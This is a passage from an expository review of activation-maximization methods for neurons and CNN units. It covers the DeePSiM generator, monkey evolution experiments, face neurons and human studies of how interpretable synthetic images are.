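DeePSiM also does a poor job of keeping a search close to photographs, since most of its images look nothing like them. A more realistic generator would keep the search closer, but it might exclude the images that excite the neuron most. The evolved images in monkey Ri were unlike photographs, and the model underestimated the responses to them, yet they drove the neurons harder than any image optimized on the model. For neurons like these, limiting the search to images where the model is accurate would avoid some false peaks but could miss the strongest images.

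## Tests of whether the strongest image shows what the unit prefers

An image can excite a unit more than any photograph in ImageNet and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. Researchers can check for this by running the search on a unit whose best image they already know and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Units with a known best image

The earlier test in which the genetic algorithm matched target pictures was of this kind, because each target served as the best image of an artificial unit. Xiao and Kreiman, like Ponce and colleagues, chose targets such as a monkey's face, a Monet painting or a photograph of Neptune. They measured how close an image came to the target by comparing either pixels or activations in pool5, the CaffeNet layer just before fc6.

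Xiao and Kreiman first computed a code directly for each target, which confirmed that DeePSiM could produce at least a rough version of the picture. They attribute part of the difference that remained after the search to the scoring, since pixel comparisons favour smooth images and pool5 loses some detail about where things are. They judged the resemblance by eye.

These units are much easier to search than a selective neuron, as a short calculation shows. If the response to an image x is −‖x − t‖², where t is the target, then the responses to two images x and y differ by

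a(x) − a(y) = 2t · (x − y) + ‖y‖² − ‖x‖².

The experimenter knows everything in this formula except t, so every comparison measures the target along one direction, however far x and y are from it. A selective neuron with bell-shaped tuning gives much less information when images are far from its peak. If its maximum response is 100 spikes per second above background, the bell formula gives 0.0004 spikes per second for an image five widths from the peak. This is about one extra spike every 45 minutes, which is too little signal to guide a search among such images.

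For units in the first layer of CaffeNet, a real network, the best patch can be calculated from the weights. Each unit multiplies a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 values, by fixed weights and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the best patch has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. Ponce and colleagues report that the evolved patches resembled these best patches. The rest of the image, more than 99 percent of it, has no effect on the unit, so whatever appears there comes from the generator and chance.

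The nearest equivalent test in living neurons comes from V1, where many neurons respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Ponce and colleagues ran six evolution experiments at four V1 sites in one monkey. They mixed in striped patterns at four angles to measure each site's preference separately. They then measured how much of the pattern ran at each angle in the central patch of the evolved images, which was about the size of the receptive field. This correlated with the site's measured preference at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data. The correlation was significant in five of the six experiments.

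The search therefore recovered a known preference from noisy spikes without any information about V1. But a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation, the test covered only one property of the image, and the patch made up about 7 percent of the picture.

Success with V1 neurons and first-layer filters is weak evidence that a search also works for deep units, because it has to get many more features right at once for those units. Better starting images raised the final activation in CaffeNet's deep layers but not in conv2. Xiao and Kreiman take this as a sign that the search comes closer to the true maximum in early layers.

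For deep units, researchers can check the images against only partial evidence of what the unit prefers. An output unit has a category label, and Ponce and colleagues found that the evolved images matched it. Nguyen and colleagues tested hidden units in a network trained to recognize scenes. Another team had already covered up small parts of photographs to find which regions excited each unit, and had asked people to label those regions. The generator's images matched the labels, and for a unit that responds to television screens they also showed people on the screen. Because the labels came from photographs, they would have missed any preference for something the photographs didn't show.

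### Whether the generator dictates the picture

DeePSiM images for output units often show a single, whole object in natural colours. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these properties come from the unit or the generator by keeping the generator the same and changing what the network had learned.

They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 categories. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet categories, and the other 1,000 held altered ImageNet photographs. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and randomly shuffled the quarters. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then used the same generator as before to search for images that excited the output units.

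The strongest images for units trained on ordinary photographs showed mostly coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. When units had been trained on altered photographs, their strongest images showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. These oddities must have come from the units, because the generator had learned from ordinary photographs.

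The test is less conclusive about ordinary networks. Each of the new networks was trained to distinguish a category from its altered twin, for example whole goldfish from cut-up goldfish, which strongly favored units that depend on how the parts fit together. CaffeNet's training didn't require that distinction. If its goldfish unit responds to orange scales and fins in any arrangement, the generator might still assemble them into a fish. The experiment shows that DeePSiM can produce unnatural images when a unit prefers them, but not that every natural-looking feature in an image affects the unit's response.

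The result also depends on DeePSiM's flexibility. BigGAN, which pulls even its reconstructions of photographs toward whole objects, might well fail the same test.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked why some output units gave clear images of an object while others gave fragments, such as patches of fur for a dog breed. They took five categories whose units gave fragments, including school bus, tabby cat and Irish terrier, and moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a typical view into new categories. After they retrained the network, the images for the new units showed whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The generator could already draw these things, so the fragments seem to reflect what the original units had learned.

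Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a unit's image shows fragments when few of its training photographs show the typical view. Only 2 percent of the school bus photographs showed it, compared with 49 percent for the brambling, a bird whose unit gave tidy images. But the share was 18 percent for cup, whose images were untidy, and 19 percent for joystick, whose images were tidy, so something else must matter too.

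The images also changed as a network learned. Early in training, the images for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue sea, and they showed the garment itself only after about 300,000 training steps. The generator stayed the same, so the change came from the unit.

Other observations suggest that the generator does affect what the images show. The method produced poor images of human and animal faces for hidden units that respond to them. Someone studying an unfamiliar unit could therefore miss a preference for faces. The generator may also explain why images from networks unlike CaffeNet were less clear, though Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be gradients passing less well through deeper networks.

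Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognizable the image is, so a clear picture isn't a sign that the search worked well. But units differ in their activation scales, so a comparison across units could hide a real relationship within each unit.

### Predicting responses to new photographs

Ponce and colleagues tested whether photographs that resemble an evolved image excite the neuron more than photographs that don't. In each of three monkeys, they ran three or four evolution experiments on the same site, each followed by the same steps:

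1. They took the best image from the last generation and recorded its activations in AlexNet's layer fc6.
2. They compared these with the activations for a large collection of photographs, either about 60,000 from their laboratory or about 100,000 from ImageNet.
3. They picked the 10 most similar photographs, 10 from the middle of the ranking and the 10 least similar.
4. They showed all 30 to the same site in the same session, along with the evolved images.

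The evolved images drew the strongest responses, followed by the photographs most similar to them. The response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, with each step from the most similar photographs to the middle group to the least similar.

This is good evidence that the evolved image is more than an accident of extrapolation. The prediction would have to work even though the nearest photographs weren't very similar to the evolved image. For one neuron, Ri-17, the fc6 activations of the 100 nearest ImageNet photographs correlated with those of the evolved image at only 0.38 on average.

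This comparison is coarse, though. The photographs nearest to Ri-17's evolved image were of cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest were of places, straight-edged textures and objects with long, straight contours. An experimenter who had seen the neuron respond to animals in ordinary photographs would have predicted the same order. A harder test would choose one set of photographs that resemble the evolved image and another that resemble the best photograph, then compare the neuron's responses to the two sets. If the first set drove the neuron more strongly, the evolved image would have provided information about the neuron's preferences that the best photograph had not.

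Ponce and colleagues also looked up the ImageNet labels of the photographs closest to each evolved image. The shapes in the photographs explained the matches better than the object names did. For monkey Ri, whose sites preferred faces, the leading labels were "macaques," "toy terrier" and "Windsor tie," and the tie photographs show people wearing them. For monkey Y1, whose sites preferred places, the labels included "espresso maker" and "whiskey jug," and the photographs shared long contours.

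### Images evolved by face neurons

Face neurons might respond to faces as a category, or to shapes and colours that faces usually contain. These explanations are hard to distinguish with photographs, because the features and the faces appear together. Bardon and colleagues used evolved images to distinguish them. These images drove the neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

A neuron in central inferotemporal cortex counted as a face neuron if its average response to faces was more than three times its average response to other objects. The test used 39 images evolved to drive such neurons and 47 evolved to drive neurons that responded less to faces than to objects. Online participants judged these images along with photographs. In one experiment they answered whether each image contained a face, and in another they rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

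| Images | Answered "yes, a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Generator's copies of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved by face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved by non-face neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

People therefore rarely saw a face in images that excited face neurons about as strongly as faces do. The second row matters because DeePSiM's images never look quite real. When Bardon and colleagues used the generator to copy photographs of faces, people still recognized most of the copies as faces. DeePSiM's style accounts for some of the low ratings, but it can't explain why people so rarely saw a face in the evolved images.

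Bardon and colleagues conclude that the face neurons respond to visual features that often go with faces. The neurons fired strongly to the evolved images, even though people gave those images low face ratings. With photographs alone, the neurons would have looked like face detectors, because their firing rates correlated with the face ratings at 0.44 on average, compared with −0.07 for the non-face neurons. Even among pictures of other objects, the more face-selective neurons tended to fire more to those that people rated as more face-like.

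Even if the search missed the neuron's best image, a single image that isn't a face but excites the neuron as strongly as faces do shows that the neuron doesn't need a face to respond that strongly. Describing the neuron's whole preference would be much harder, because someone who had only the evolved image might never guess how strongly the neuron responds to faces.

The evolved images did look somewhat like faces. When participants chose from five labels that included "face," they picked it for 44 percent of the images from face neurons and 27 percent of those from non-face neurons, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. When asked to describe the images from face neurons in a single word, they most often said "monkey."

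One weakness of the study is that the neurons were from monkeys but the judges were people, who might not see a face where a monkey does. Bardon and colleagues also note that a group of neurons could represent faces as a category even if its individual neurons don't.

Brain scans allow a test at the level of whole regions. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimized images for five regions of the human visual cortex, using a model of each region's responses but no generator. In new scans of two people, the targeted response was the highest for four of the five regions. The images made for the fusiform face area contained recognizable parts of faces, which could not have come from a generator because none was used. But the region's response combines the activity of many cells, so its image may show only what they have in common.

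### Whether photographs explain a unit better

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could use a unit's strong images to predict its response to other pictures. Participants looked at images that strongly or weakly excited part of an Inception network, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images as a guide and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only one strong image, the figures fell to 65 and 73 percent.

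Synthetic images were informative, but participants made fewer than half as many errors with photographs. The task favoured photographs to some extent, because the new pictures were photographs too. Participants could match a dog with a dog, even if the unit responded only to its fur. The new photographs were also extreme cases, and finer distinctions might have given a different result. The synthetic images came from the method of Olah and colleagues, which uses no generator, so it is unknown how well people would do with generator-made images.

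If a synthetic image for a network's "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They measured the similarity at each layer of an Inception network, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so an image for the cat unit produced activations about as different from a cat photograph's as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

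These images also came from the method of Olah and colleagues. A realistic generator's images would probably score higher, because they share more edges, textures and object parts with photographs. But a high score could come from the generator's realism, so it wouldn't show that the unit depends on all those features. Geirhos and colleagues say the test can expose an unreliable method but can't prove that a method is reliable.

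They also showed that a network's responses to photographs can be completely separate from its responses to synthetic images. They gave a trained network extra units that detect which kind of image it is receiving and switch its behaviour accordingly. The altered network classified 68.7 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 69.1 percent before, but searches for its units' strongest images returned whatever the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. This proves that normal responses to photographs don't guarantee a meaningful strongest image, though nobody would expect ordinary training to produce such a switch.

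A theorem in the same work makes the point more general. For most kinds of function, knowing the strongest and weakest images and their activations isn't enough to guarantee good predictions for any other image. Even two simple weighted sums can show why. Let an image be two numbers between 0 and 1, and take the units

a(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and b(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Suppose two units each compute a weighted sum of two pixels whose values range from 0 to 1, with weights (0.9, 0.1) for the first unit and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. Both units score highest, at 1, on the image (1, 1) and lowest, at 0, on (0, 0), so a perfect search would return the same images and scores for both. But the image (1, 0) scores 0.9 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second. CaffeNet's first-layer filters have the same problem, because the best patch shows only the sign of each weight. Limiting the image's total contrast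 instead of each pixel's range would help with weighted sums like these, since the best image would then be proportional to the weights.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and a typical trained unit may be much more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthetic images useful for exploring a network, provided researchers combine them with photographs and don't use them to confirm a hypothesis. Photographs can also mislead, since others have shown that someone who can alter a network can manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

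Later work has tried to make synthetic images more like what a network normally processes. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) avoid learned generators for the reason Olah and colleagues gave. They adjust the pixels of an image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. For an output unit, they use photographs of its category, and for a hidden unit, they use the photograph patches that excite it most. For hidden units, they also give more weight to the activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass behind an animal counts for less than the animal.

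Görgün and colleagues report that people found these images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. The images should also do well on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, since the method makes the network's internal responses to them resemble its responses to photographs. But an image made to match the unit's best photographs can summarize what they share and is unlikely to reveal a preference that no photograph satisfies, which is one reason for synthesizing images.

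*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes three ways to score synthetic images for output units. One compares how the network's intermediate layers respond to the images and to photographs of the category. The paper warns that none of the three is enough on its own. None of these studies tests DeePSiM's super stimuli, so it is still unknown whether the network processes those images more normally.

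### More than one best image

Even an image that accurately shows what a unit prefers may be only one of many that do. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search on the same CaffeNet units, starting from ten different sets of random codes. The final activations were similar, but the images differed in detail. In the 2019 version of the study, they note that the colours and shapes were much the same across starts.

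To find out how such images are related, they moved in a straight line between two final codes for the same unit. The images along the way excited the unit more than most ImageNet photographs do. For units in layers fc6 and fc8, however, the midpoint image excited the unit clearly less than the image at either end.

Xiao and Kreiman give two possible explanations. The unit may have separate groups of strong images with weaker images between them, or the strong images may form one connected, curved set, like the rim of a volcano. A straight line between opposite points on the rim passes through the crater, but a path around the rim stays high. Activation could therefore drop along a straight line between two strong images in either case, so testing only that line can't tell the two explanations apart. With a network unit, a researcher could instead search for any path between the two images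 along which activation stays high. If repeated attempts failed, separate groups would become more likely. Wang and Ponce's study of level sets already suggests separate groups for some units.

Lower contrast may also explain part of the dip, because a DeePSiM image loses contrast as its code gets shorter. Averaging two codes of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter code, 71 percent as long if they are at right angles. The resulting image would be paler and could excite the unit less even if its pattern were just as good. Moving between the codes along an arc would avoid this problem by keeping the length constant.

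For living neurons, Ponce and colleagues checked whether repeated searches at the same site gave more similar images than searches at sites in different monkeys. The best of the 20 similarity measures they tried compared the images' activations in a middle layer of CaffeNet. With it, they could tell same-site pairs from different-site pairs about as well as they could for network units. But comparing sites in different monkeys made the test easier, because one monkey's electrodes were in the left half of the brain and the others' were in the right, so the position of the main shape alone could have separated some pairs.

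A single search can also miss kinds of image that a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues cite a neuron in the human brain that responded to the actress Halle Berry's face, to pictures of her in costume and to her printed name, a range that no single picture could show. They found hints of similar variety in CaffeNet when they searched for images that excited two output units at once. Searching for "prison" and "candles" together produced a prison seen from outside at night, and "American lobster" and "candles" produced people eating lobster from a plate. The usual searches for one unit had not produced these views.

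Some units, such as first-layer filters with no zero weights, have exactly one preferred input. A deep unit also has a highest possible activation, but several very different images may come close to it. If ten searches reach activations within about 10 percent of one another, the highest may be due to a lucky starting point. The image from that search is then better understood as one example of what excites the unit.

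Features that recur across searches are a better guide to what a unit prefers than any single image. But a feature can also recur because of the generator, as the patch just right of centre did in some of the monkey experiments. Repeating the search with a different generator guards against this. When Wang and Ponce searched with both DeePSiM and BigGAN, the two images for a neuron had only slightly more in common than expected by chance.
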